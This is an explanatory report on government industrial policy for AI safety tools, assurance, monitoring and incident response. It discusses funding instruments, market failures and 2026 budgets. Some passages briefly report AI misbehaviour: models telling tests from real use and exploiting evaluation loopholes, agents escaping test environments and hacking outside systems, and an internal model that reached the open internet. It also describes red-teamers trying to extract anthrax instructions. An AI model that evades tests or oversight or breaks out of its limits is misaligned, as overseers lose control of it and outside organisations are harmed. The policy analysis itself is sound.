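# Industrial policy for AI safety tools, assurance services and incident response

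## What governments would be building, and why it is called industrial policy

Industrial policy is government action to change what an economy produces, by funding, buying, investing, setting standards or coordinating firms. Governments have traditionally used it to promote industries such as steel, cars, ships and semiconductors. In AI safety, they would use the same instruments to promote things the market supplies in small amounts or not at all: tools for testing and securing AI systems, independent checks on AI developers, and teams that can act when a system causes damage. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly American and Chinese, develop these models.

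### Industrial policy, regulation and research funding

Economists have never settled on one definition of industrial policy. *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, collects several, ranging from any state support for a particular industry to a long process of building institutions. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) offers a definition that suits AI safety well: policies that explicitly aim to transform the structure of economic activity in pursuit of some public goal. The goal is often growth, but it can be cleaner energy or jobs in a poor region, so safety fits too. The distinguishing feature of industrial policy is that a government chooses to promote one activity and, usually without saying so, passes over another. The definition also covers particular kinds of research and services, including audits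 and emergency teams.

Regulation, in the everyday sense, restricts or requires conduct. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policies that restrict activities from policies that enable them by creating incentives or the right conditions. A government is regulating when it obliges a developer to test a model for bioweapons knowledge before release, and using industrial policy when it pays a laboratory to design the test. Each is weaker alone, because the law depends on a test that works and the laboratory needs someone to use the test it designs.

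Industrial policy and regulation overlap. A technical standard gives buyers and sellers a shared reference, and a later law can make the same standard compulsory. A legal duty to undergo audits creates an audit industry. Juhász and colleagues count exemptions from specific regulations among the tools of industrial policy, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a critical collection of essays on national AI strategies, also counts competition law.

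Ordinary science funding aims to produce knowledge. Researchers propose most of the questions, and a good paper counts as success. UKRI, the UK's public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, roughly on this model. Industrial policy aims to build a capacity that lasts after the research is published, such as a maintained test suite or a firm with trained staff. The two also overlap. UKRI promises "real-world products" and better public services from its AI funding, and the UK AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each for research with a purpose the government chose, safeguarding societal systems.

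### The three kinds of capacity

Two public bodies already do some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models and funds safety research. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Department of Commerce, tests models and develops standards. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, and no law obliges AI companies or other federal agencies to listen to CAISI.

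Safety tools are software, hardware and methods for testing, monitoring, securing or verifying AI systems, such as a test suite for dangerous capabilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the AI Security Institute trying to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. They asked for the ingredients in various ways, and when the system refused they turned to a custom algorithm. Turning such a session into a test suite means standardizing the requests, attack methods and scoring so that others can repeat it on every new model and compare results. This work takes rare skills. A job advertisement from the institute (AI Security Institute, 2026) lists virologists, bacteriologists and machine-learning engineers on its chemical and biological team, which studies what models can do and how well their safeguards hold.

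Such a suite also goes out of date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. AI agents, which carry out many steps without human prompting, add another difficulty. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it made the booking and miss any serious mistake along the way.

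Assurance means measuring and evaluating an AI system or its developer and reporting how far people can trust it, often through an independent third party. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. To provide assurance, an outside auditor could compare one of these frameworks with the company's records, interview staff, rerun some tests, and tell a regulator, insurer or customer whether the company had followed it.

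Current practice falls well short of that. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, the Associated Press reported, but their companies can limit the evaluators' access or drop the evaluations. That control makes an audit less useful to anyone outside the company that commissioned it.

Response capacity is the people, authority, information channels and equipment needed to detect, contain and recover from an AI incident. The British Budget of October 2026 included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If an agent left its test environment and was working from rented servers with stolen passwords, the response team would need analysts who can reconstruct what it did, a contact at the developer who can be reached at night,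 and the power to make a hosting company switch machines off. Funding can pay for the analysts, but the power to switch machines off probably has to come from legislation or prior agreements.

Such a team also needs to know which events it should handle. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarises voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026. The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight, with no operator or attacker directing it. Conventional computer security focuses on finding an intruder, but a control incident may not involve one.

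### Resilience and the safety of the model

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI failures or misuse. It relies on protections outside the AI model. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to grow anthrax is a protection inside the model, and it does not stop someone from using a rival model that lacks the refusal or a copy with the refusal removed.

Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt so that the next one does less harm. For a biological attack, companies that synthesise DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health services can detect an outbreak early, trace contacts and hold stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics. Governments can then strengthen international biosecurity rules. All of these measures work even if the attacker used an unknown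 model or no AI at all.

This breadth is attractive, but it makes results hard to show. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most such measures are in an AI context. Measures also depend on one another. For example, after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because airline staff could not get to work by road or rail. Some defensive tools are also equally useful to attackers, who can run the same software to find security holes.

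### The economic ideas behind the argument

Arguments over whether the state should pay for any of this rest on a few standard concepts.

A *public good* is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published test method comes close. Any developer can copy it, so whoever paid for it will struggle to earn the money back. Governments that provide such goods still have to choose what to provide. Juhász and colleagues give the example that a government can build a port near the copper mine or near the steel complex, but seldom near both. Likewise, training specialists to test models for biological risks leaves less for other kinds of training.

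An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. AI developers bear only part of the potential harm from the risks they create, as Bengio and colleagues note, so they have less reason to spend on prevention. Spending on protection also benefits others. For example, a hospital that secures its network also protects the suppliers connected to it, who pay nothing towards the work. When benefits are spread this widely, each party tends to invest too little.

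*Information asymmetry* exists when one side of a deal knows much more than the other. A developer has seen how its model behaved in training, but a customer or minister has not and may be unable to tell a careful company from a careless one. Being careful then earns a company little in the market. Assurance is meant to close this information gap.

*Coordination failure* arises when several investments would each pay off only if the others were made too. Few firms will train AI auditors while hardly anyone buys audits, and insurers can't reasonably require audits while auditors are scarce. The remedy can be cheap. Juhász and colleagues point out that a government may only need to get the parties to commit at the same time, or to offer a guarantee, which it won't have to pay out if the investments succeed.

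One argument against public spending is *crowding out*, which happens when public money displaces private effort. Very few people can test a frontier model well. If a government laboratory hires ten of them away from private evaluators, total testing grows by less than the work those ten do, although the testing may become more independent.

*Capture* happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with. Carvão and colleagues trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that firms with a concentrated stake in a decision will work harder to influence it than the public, whose stake is spread across many people. Capture doesn't require corruption. Firms' expertise and the movement of officials between government and industry are often enough. In the AI Now Institute's collection, Matt Davies warned that AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, might end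 up providing voluntary services to large incumbent companies.

Critics of industrial policy add that governments rarely know where markets are failing, and so cannot pick winners. Juhász and colleagues answer that a government only needs to be able to stop supporting the losers. Their American example is two federal loan guarantees, one to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which failed miserably, and a similar one that helped Tesla survive. This answer is harder to apply to safety spending, because failures are harder to identify. A solar company's failure shows up in its accounts, but a response team that nobody has called on may be a waste of money or may just not have been needed that year.

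### Why budgets took it up in 2026

Concern rose in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Then, on 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days later, the British government justified new spending by arguing that the economic gains from AI depend on infrastructure and public services that can withstand such threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Security accounted for more than £415 million of an AI package of over £700 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade association techUK. That is an unusually large share. The AI Now Institute found in 2024 that AI industrial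 policy largely promoted national prowess, with computing power a key focus, and the plans that CIGI listed a year later were mostly about data centres and competitiveness. Britain's 2025 Spending Review gave AISI £240 million out of £2 billion for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, while a unit to back British AI could receive up to £500 million and public computing capacity for AI was to grow twentyfold.

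### The comparison with digital infrastructure

Critical digital infrastructure means the shared networks, software and services that much of the economy depends on, whoever owns them. A great many websites run on the programming language PHP, for example, but few of their owners pay for its upkeep, and a flaw in it affects all of them at once. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reported that one such flaw took 32 government services offline in Britain. Test methods and incident records for AI are similar in that many organisations would use them, but no single one has much reason to maintain them.

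Governments have dealt with this problem before. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder, paid for work that led to the internet. Public money later supported emergency response teams for computer security, databases of known software vulnerabilities and schemes for certifying secure products. Some of these have decades of budgets, staffing and failures to study, and AI safety has almost nothing comparable. But the choice of cases calls for a little caution. The internet is famous because it worked, and Juhász and colleagues complain that both sides of the industrial policy debate have relied on their favourite examples.

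The comparison misleads most on speed. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026), the UK technology secretary, said in April 2026 that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight. At that rate, they would double nine times during a three-year grant. A test designed for one generation of models may be of little use for the next, whereas an old entry in a vulnerability database stays accurate for the version of the program it describes. Carvão and colleagues describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who can steer a technology easily only while its effects are still unclear. Officials who write multi-year funding programmes face much the same problem.

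It also misleads about who knows what. The internet's basic protocols were public documents, and the officials who paid for them could read everything that mattered. Frontier developers keep their training methods and much of their internal testing private, and Kendall said five companies held 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60 per cent a year earlier. A testing body's position is closer to dependence than to the division of labour presented in the UK government's *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), in which government contributes classified intelligence and industry contributes speed and engineering talent. Researchers who study ordinary software can usually buy or download a copy, but AISI needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model, and sometimes a foreign government's as well. In September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI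 and Anthropic to withhold their latest models from British testers until American laboratories had done their own tests, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026). AISI was testing frontier models again by mid-October, after British officials raised the matter with the White House.

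## Deciding whether public money is needed

Before paying for a safety tool or service, a government needs to know four things: what companies would supply without help, why that falls short, whether money or a rule is the better remedy, and what harm the intervention could do. The order matters because a gap in the market alone isn't a reason to spend. Some gaps close once the right people hear about them, and others exist because nobody wants the product.

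### What companies would supply, and why it falls short

AI companies already pay for a good deal of safety work because a chatbot that insults customers or a model that leaks passwords would lose them business. They have less commercial reason to prevent harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. A company applying for a grant has an interest in saying it would do nothing without one, so its past budgets and its competitors' unsubsidised work are better evidence of what it would do.

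The cause of a shortfall largely determines the remedy. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes several reasons why research on AI reliability and security might lag. A bigger government research budget is the main remedy only if funders lack money. If they don't know that a gap exists, a published list of priorities may be enough. If too few people have the skills, extra grants will mostly bid up salaries until scholarships or visas bring in more people. If independent researchers can't get access to the most advanced models, the useful step is to persuade or require companies to grant it.

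### A tool that the developer will not buy

Suppose a monitoring tool would cost a developer £5 million and prevent £20 million of expected losses (the size of the possible losses multiplied by their likelihood). Only £2 million of those losses would fall on the developer, for example through lost customers, and the other £18 million would fall on outsiders. Society would gain £15 million from the purchase, but the developer would be spending £5 million to save £2 million, so it wouldn't buy the tool.

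A subsidy of just over £3 million would change the developer's decision, because its share of the price would drop below £2 million. Making the developer liable for the full loss would also change the decision, because it would then be spending £5 million to avoid a bill of £20 million. The table shows how much each party bears in millions of pounds, with the subsidy rounded to 3.

| | No intervention | Subsidy | Full liability |
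|---|---|---|---|
| Does the developer buy the tool? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cost to the developer | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Cost to taxpayers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Expected loss to outsiders | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Both remedies cut the total cost from £20 million to £5 million, but they differ in who pays. Under the subsidy, taxpayers pay £3 million and the developer is no worse off. Under liability, the developer and probably its customers pay the whole cost. Anyone who thinks companies should pay for the risks they create will prefer liability, and so will most finance ministries.

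But liability works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the £20 million comes from a 1 per cent chance of a £2 billion disaster, and the developer has assets of £200 million. It can't pay out more than it owns, so its expected bill is 1 per cent of £200 million, or £2 million, and the tool still isn't worth buying. The developer would need assets of more than £500 million before the threat of a lawsuit made the tool worth buying. The largest AI companies own far more than that, but the same arithmetic applies to them when the possible disaster is larger. Victims also have to prove which system harmed them.

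Subsidies have a different weakness. Officials rarely know what a tool is worth to a developer, so a developer that claims it would gain nothing from the tool can ask for £5 million instead of £3 million. Some developers would also have bought the tool without a subsidy. If ten developers each receive £3 million and four of them would have bought it anyway, the government spends £30 million to get six extra tools, or £5 million for each. That is still a good deal at these numbers, but a much worse one than £3 million per tool.

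The government could also require every developer to use the tool. Such a rule needs no subsidy or lawsuit, but it can't produce a tool that nobody has invented, and it may keep an old tool in use after better ones appear. The case for public money is therefore strongest while the tool is still an idea. Sometimes the only obstacle is that developers have failed to coordinate. If five developers could share a tool that costs £5 million, and each valued it at £2 million, it would be worth £10 million to them together and they would not need a subsidy.

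### What harm the intervention could do

The case for a subsidy in this example depends far more on whether the tool works than on the cost of providing the money. If raising and administering the £3 million cost another £1.5 million, society would still gain £13.5 million. But if the tool had only an even chance of working, society's expected gain would fall from £15 million to £5 million. The developer would then expect to save only £1 million, so it would need a subsidy of just over £4 million. If the chance were below one in four, the tool's expected benefit to society would be less than its price. Many measures against AI risk are still unproven.

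Crowding out and capture are harder to quantify. Companies may also learn to wait for a grant before buying things they would once have paid for themselves.

### A model of the AI supply chain

The example has only one company, but much of the AI that people use comes from firms that build products on another company's model, and both have some reason to invest in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), Tsoy analyses this arrangement mathematically, with one provider selling access to its model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider doesn't bear that damage directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

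The provider moves first and chooses how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much to invest in safety itself, and finally chooses how much to sell. Tsoy measures the investment by the number of training examples that each party collects:

safety level = k + n^ρ

Here k is the number of examples the firm collects, n is the number the provider collects, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's business. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the firm's own. The firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

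cost = a + b / (safety level)^β

The term a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost of accidents without additional safety training, and β measures how quickly training reduces that extra cost. Each further example helps less than the one before, so at some point the firm stops.

Every firm therefore has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider doesn't supply. If the target is 150 and the provider's data is worth 100, the firm adds 50. If the provider raises its contribution to 120, the firm adds only 30 and the total stays at 150. Until the provider's contribution passes the target, firms cut their own spending by as much as the provider increases its spending. A grant to a model developer could therefore save its customers money without making anyone safer.

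A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, so firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. They may even invest more than is best for the industry and its consumers together. Tsoy's formula implies that this happens with as few as three firms if their products are close substitutes (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), but takes eight firms at 0.5. But each additional competitor also reduces the profits that safety would protect, so the firms' target falls as their number grows.

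The provider has the opposite problem, because its data helps every firm at once but its fees recover only part of the benefit. With a subscription fee, a ρ of 0.5 and enough bargaining power to win half the gain, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would be better off if they jointly paid it to collect more, but they don't because each negotiates separately. In the model, the provider always collects too little when the firms are also investing. If it is doing all the safety work, it may invest too little or too much, depending on its bargaining power and how fiercely its customers compete.

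Tsoy then compares the ways a government could intervene.

| Measure | Effect on safety | Effect on profits | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | Rises if the minimum exceeds the firms' own target | Can fall, and firms may give up AI if the rule is too strict | Enforcement only |
| Audit of the provider's model | Never falls, but rises only when the provider's contribution passes the firms' target | A moderate standard can raise the industry's total, while a strict one may drive the provider out | Enforcement only |
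| Fines for accidents | Rises | Fall | Enforcement only |
| Subsidy for safety investment | Rises if the money goes to the firms while they are investing, or to the provider once they have stopped | Rise | The subsidy |

In an extension of the model, if a government only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, only the access fee changes, because the provider passes the cost back to the firms. New liability can raise safety, but it also makes the whole business less profitable and so reduces the amount worth investing. Liability worked in the earlier example because it made the developer responsible for £18 million of losses that no company had been bearing.

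These results rest on strong assumptions. Tsoy assumes that firms are identical, that the AI model doesn't allow one firm to drive out the others, that every rule is perfectly enforced, and that extra safety training never makes the AI model less useful. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk, and the main measure of welfare omits direct harm to consumers. The analysis therefore mostly covers the £2 million that companies bear and is of little use for the £18 million. The direction of some results also depends on the set-up. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, with one provider and one firm, weak safety regulation made things worse, which doesn't happen in Tsoy's. The point about displaced spending is probably the most useful one for a grant-maker, since officials can check for it by asking what a developer's customers already spend.

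### Which research the experts would fund

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed researchers to find out which kinds of technical research would repay extra money. They invited 515 researchers, chosen mainly for having published relevant work, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey covered 105 research areas, and respondents rated only the ones they knew, from 1 to 5. "Importance" meant agreement that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. "Tractability" meant agreement that an additional $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25, and left out 29 areas that had too few ratings.

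The highest-scoring area was forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow (21.25), followed by tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (20.22), tests for deception and similar behaviour (20.19) and monitoring of AI agents (19.70). The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area. All three gave it 5, and if one had given it 4, it would have dropped to third place. Agent monitoring had nine ratings and is a safer choice, although respondents warned that the same tools could be used for surveillance and wanted monitoring to stay outside direct government control.

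Other areas scored well on importance but poorly on tractability, and most of them involve security engineering. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, scored 4.50 and 3.25. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such work needs larger programmes over several years. The case for public money is arguably stronger for this work than for the areas at the top of the ranking, because a charity can pay for a $10 million project but few private funders can sustain a large engineering programme.

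The survey didn't measure neglect, because it didn't ask how much anyone was already spending, although people sometimes read it as a list of neglected areas. O'Brien and colleagues consider tests for dangerous capabilities underfunded, and five of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle. But the respondents were rating fields close to their own, and researchers seldom say that more money for their field would be wasted. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. Of the 43 who described their background, only one worked mainly in government. The answers are also nearly two years old and predate AISI's funding in the 2025 Spending Review.

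### Arguments for public investment

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues for spending on safety on the grounds of national competition, whereas most such arguments rest on the harm it would prevent. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, as accidents are in other complex and tightly connected systems. A country's gain from AI is then its benefits minus the cost of accidents. A country that develops advanced AI later but handles accidents better could therefore overtake the first in the years that follow. In Jackson's notional example, the runner-up does so with accident costs only 5 per cent lower than the first country's.

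Whether such a small advantage matters depends on how costly the accidents are. Suppose AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and costs of 90, so that it gains 10. The runner-up has the same benefits but 5% lower costs, so it gains 14.5. If the leader started five years earlier, it is 50 ahead, and the runner-up catches up after about 11 years. Now suppose the leader's costs are only 10 a year. The leader gains 90 and the runner-up 90.5, the head start is worth 450, and catching up takes 900 years. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the milder scenarios. It is a way to win the race only if accidents cancel out most of the benefits of AI.

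Even in that world, the state wouldn't have to pay for everything. Many of Jackson's recommendations, such as limiting what AI agents can do and keeping manual systems as a fallback, protect the company that adopts them, so that company can pay for them. The argument for a public role is stronger where one firm's carelessness exposes others. After 11 September 2001, researchers worried that businesses would not invest in protection if damage could still reach them through a less careful neighbour. Companies can deal with this by acting together, but a government may have to organise them. Jackson suggests that protecting power grids and information networks would do the most to stop damage from spreading.

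In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. The letter asked the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI. IFP finds the dangers plausible but hard to measure, so it recommends 23 preparatory measures that it believes would have low costs or clear benefits even if the risk proved small. It wants the measures to focus on serious and irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse.

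A government can adopt low-regret measures, which bring benefits whether or not a feared disaster happens, without first settling how likely the disaster is. Suppose a measure costs £10 million and would avert £400 million of damage if the risk turns out to be real. On those figures alone, it is worth buying if the chance that the risk is real is above 2.5 per cent. If the measure also brings £6 million of everyday benefits, such as fewer ordinary cyberattacks, the threshold drops to 1 per cent. Waiting is also dangerous because voters frightened by an incident may demand a crude response, and IFP gives the example of a ban on AI data centres.

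But this test is easy to pass, because almost any public project does some good even if the risk it guards against never appears. IFP's own list includes controls on chip exports and more electricity for data centres. The test can rule out bad ideas, but it doesn't rank the good ones, which compete for the same money and the same few specialists.

In April 2026 OpenAI published 20 industrial policy proposals, 11 on jobs, taxes and access to AI and nine on safety and resilience. The safety proposals include auditing standards, plans for containing dangerous models and a system for reporting incidents. In *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI accepts that markets normally do well on their own, but argues that industrial policy can help when new technologies bring risks that existing institutions aren't equipped to manage. The company has seen its own models fail in ways outsiders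 have not, so its view that present institutions are inadequate deserves some weight. The official announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the ideas as "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 for developing them. By June the company had received more than 400 responses.

Many readers of OpenAI's proposals doubted the company's motives. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (2026) reported that trust in OpenAI was a central question for them, and that The New Yorker had published a long investigation of Altman, the company's chief executive, on the same day. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* also suspected self-interest but found the proposals more comprehensive than anything public bodies had produced.

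A self-interested proposal can still be sound, but the self-interest bears on who should pay. Salvaggio (2026) complains in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, an opinion piece for the website Tech Policy Press, that OpenAI wants the public to fund work it once promised to do itself. Salvaggio writes that the company promised one of its safety teams 20 per cent of its computing power, gave it 1 or 2 per cent, and later dissolved the team. Public money is hard to justify for research that a rich company could pay for and that mainly makes its own product safer. It's easier to justify for an industry-wide incident reporting system, since no single developer could run one that its competitors would trust.

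### Arguments against it

Free-market critics would drop such programmes. In *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank, Crews (2026) argues that research subsidies, public testbeds, standards boards and partnerships with industry tend to favour a handful of dominant firms. Crews says that small companies struggle with the paperwork, dissenting researchers get no grants, and the programmes are almost impossible to end. A later government could also use them to impose its political preferences on the technology. Crews would rely on insurance, contracts and competition to contain the risk.

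Crews also doubts there is a market failure to correct. US agencies already buy and fund AI, and in some cases shield contractors from liability, so the government partly creates companies' incentives. Any test of whether to spend public money should consider this early. A contractor has less reason to prevent losses that the government has promised to cover, and withdrawing that promise would cost nothing.

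The alternatives Crews prefers also have gaps. A contract protects only the people who sign it, and the £18 million in the example falls on people who have signed nothing. Insurers need some way to estimate the risk. Jackson recalls that after September 2001 many people feared insurers would stop covering terrorism because they couldn't predict future attacks, and sees similar uncertainty about AI. Public testing and good incident records might therefore help the private insurance market Crews wants. Crews also blames regulation for brittle infrastructure, citing the ransomware attack that shut the Colonial fuel pipeline. But that case supports the other side at least as well, because an attack on one company left filling stations across the region without petrol.

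Crews is more convincing about incumbents. IFP, for example, wants CAISI to be able to contract directly with frontier AI companies and subsidise computing power for their safety teams. This might well make their models safer, but it would also pay the largest companies for something their smaller competitors have to fund themselves, and give CAISI a financial relationship with companies whose models it tests.

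Other critics want the state to do more, through binding rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that included outside audits of frontier models, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. Salvaggio points out that the company's 2026 proposals contain several of the same ideas in a softer form. OpenAI may have thought that a state was the wrong body to regulate AI, as Salvaggio allows, but the episode points to a wider problem with subsidies and voluntary schemes. They let ministers show that they have acted and give companies a reason to call legislation unnecessary. The public then pays for precautions that a law could have required of the developer. In Tsoy's model, audits and fines raise safety without any subsidy, which lends this argument some support.

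But rules need working tests and competent auditors, and both are scarce. Talk of voluntary schemes has also not prevented all legislation, since California and New York now require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. These laws are fairly weak. According to IFP, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which a model it was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. SB 1047 would have gone further, and it combined rules with public investment by including a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

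## Choosing how to pay

A government funding a safety tool can pay before or after the developer produces results. Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work before results exist, so taxpayers bear most of the loss if the project fails. Pull funding, such as a prize or a promise to buy, pays only for results, so the developer bears most of the loss from a failure. Many schemes combine the two.

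### Seven ways to pay

Grants, free computing access and tax credits all pay for effort. A grant covers some or all of a project's cost. Free computing access gives a team time on a public supercomputer, which helps if the team lacks machines but not if it is short of engineers. A tax credit refunds part of what a company spends on qualifying work. With tax credits, officials don't have to choose between projects, but they must define what qualifies, and companies can relabel ordinary engineering as safety research.

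A prize rewards whoever best meets a published goal. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered prizes for software that finds and repairs security holes, and governments could offer others for technology that verifies compliance with AI agreements. Small teams can rarely afford to work unpaid for months, so organisers often add grants. In the second round of the UK's Manchester Prize, ten teams working on clean energy each received £100,000 before competing for £1 million, so the advance payments equalled the prize, according to figures in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ten British AI breakthroughs set to cut bills and heat homes*.

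An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or to top up its price, if it meets a stated specification. The sponsor pays as the product sells, so the developer also has to produce it in quantity and find customers, which a prize winner may never do.

In early-stage procurement, a public body pays a company to develop and test something the body might later use. With public equity, the government buys shares in a company. Taxpayers then share in any profit, as the law firm Travers Smith points out, but officials have to judge companies as an investor would.

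| Instrument | Who loses if the project fails | When the government pays | What it must specify | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Taxpayers, and the firm for any share it funds | Before or during the work | A topic and a way to rank applicants | A final report but no usable tool |
| Prize | The competitors | After a win | A goal and a fair way to judge it | No winner, or a winning entry that nobody uses |
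| Advance market commitment | The developer and its investors | As customers buy the product | Quality, price and quantity, years ahead | No product, or one that passes the test and works badly |
| Early-stage procurement | Mostly taxpayers | In stages, as work proceeds | A problem it wants solved | A successful trial with no order afterwards |
| Public equity | All shareholders, including taxpayers | When it buys the shares | Which companies to back, and on what terms | Losses, or profits from a product that does nothing for safety |
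| Tax credit | The firm, and taxpayers for the refunded share | After the firm has spent the money | Which activities count | Rising claims with little extra work |
| Free computing access | Taxpayers, and the firm for its staff time | During the work | Who may use the machines, and for how long | Idle machines, or results that nobody needed |

### A grant and a commitment of equal cost

Suppose a firm could build a tool that detects when AI agents exceed their permissions. Development would cost £6 million and has a 30 per cent chance of success, and a working tool would earn £8 million from private customers. The firm's expected income is £2.4 million, which is £3.6 million less than the cost, so it won't start. A grant has to cover the gap:

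grant = 6 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.6

A commitment pays out only if the tool works, so the reward for success has to make up for the likelihood of failure:

0.3 × (8 + top-up) = 6, so the top-up = 12

If a project has a 30 per cent chance of success, a commitment to pay £12 million when it succeeds costs the government £3.6 million on average, the same as a £3.6 million grant. But the two are very different to budget for. Ten such grants cost £36 million for certain, while ten such commitments cost nothing if every project fails and £120 million if they all succeed. A finance ministry has to be ready for either outcome.

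Other instruments have to fill the same £3.6 million gap. A tax credit would need to refund 60 per cent of the development cost, far more than ordinary research credits do. If the government paid the whole £6 million in return for all the income, it could expect to get £2.4 million back and lose the rest. No investor who wanted a normal return would accept that deal. Equity on market terms can therefore help a good company that private investors have overlooked, but it can't fund a tool that mostly benefits people who will never buy it.

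### Why the two rarely cost the same

The calculation assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. But the firm knows its own engineers, and may privately put its chances of success at 10 per cent. Under the commitment, it would then expect to spend £6 million to earn £2 million, so it would stay away. It should also refuse the grant if it had to add £2.4 million of its own money for expected earnings of £0.8 million. But if the grant covers the full cost, or the firm can stop when the public money runs out, it has good reason to apply.

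Commitments keep out weak projects better than grants do, but they overpay strong ones. A firm with a 50 per cent chance of success needs a top-up of only £4 million. If the government promises £12 million, it pays that firm £6 million on average, compared with £3.6 million for the grant. Reducing the promise to avoid this is risky, because at £11 million the original firm, with its 30 per cent chance, would not start. Promising £13 million, which is more than that firm needs, would cost the government only £0.3 million more on average.

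Capital is also more expensive for a start-up than for the government. With the grant, the firm has to raise £2.4 million, but with the commitment it has to raise the full £6 million and wait. If it waits three years and its investors want an expected return of 15 per cent a year, the grant would have to rise to about £4.4 million and the top-up to about £22.4 million. That top-up would cost the government £6.7 million on average, or about £6 million in today's money if it borrows at 4 per cent. This affects small firms most, and many safety start-ups are small.

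The firm may also doubt that the government will pay. If it sees only an 80 per cent chance that ministers will keep their word, the top-up has to be £15 million, and a government that keeps its word will pay £4.5 million on average. British firms have some reason for doubt, because after the 2024 election the new government shelved £1.3 billion of technology and AI projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. The department responsible said the previous government had promised the money but never budgeted for it, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour drops Edinburgh exascale supercomputer but funds more AI*. City AM's *UK Government doles out £32m for AI projects* noted that ministers had announced the projects less than a year earlier. An investor will therefore value a signed contract, or money set aside in a separate account, more than a ministerial speech.

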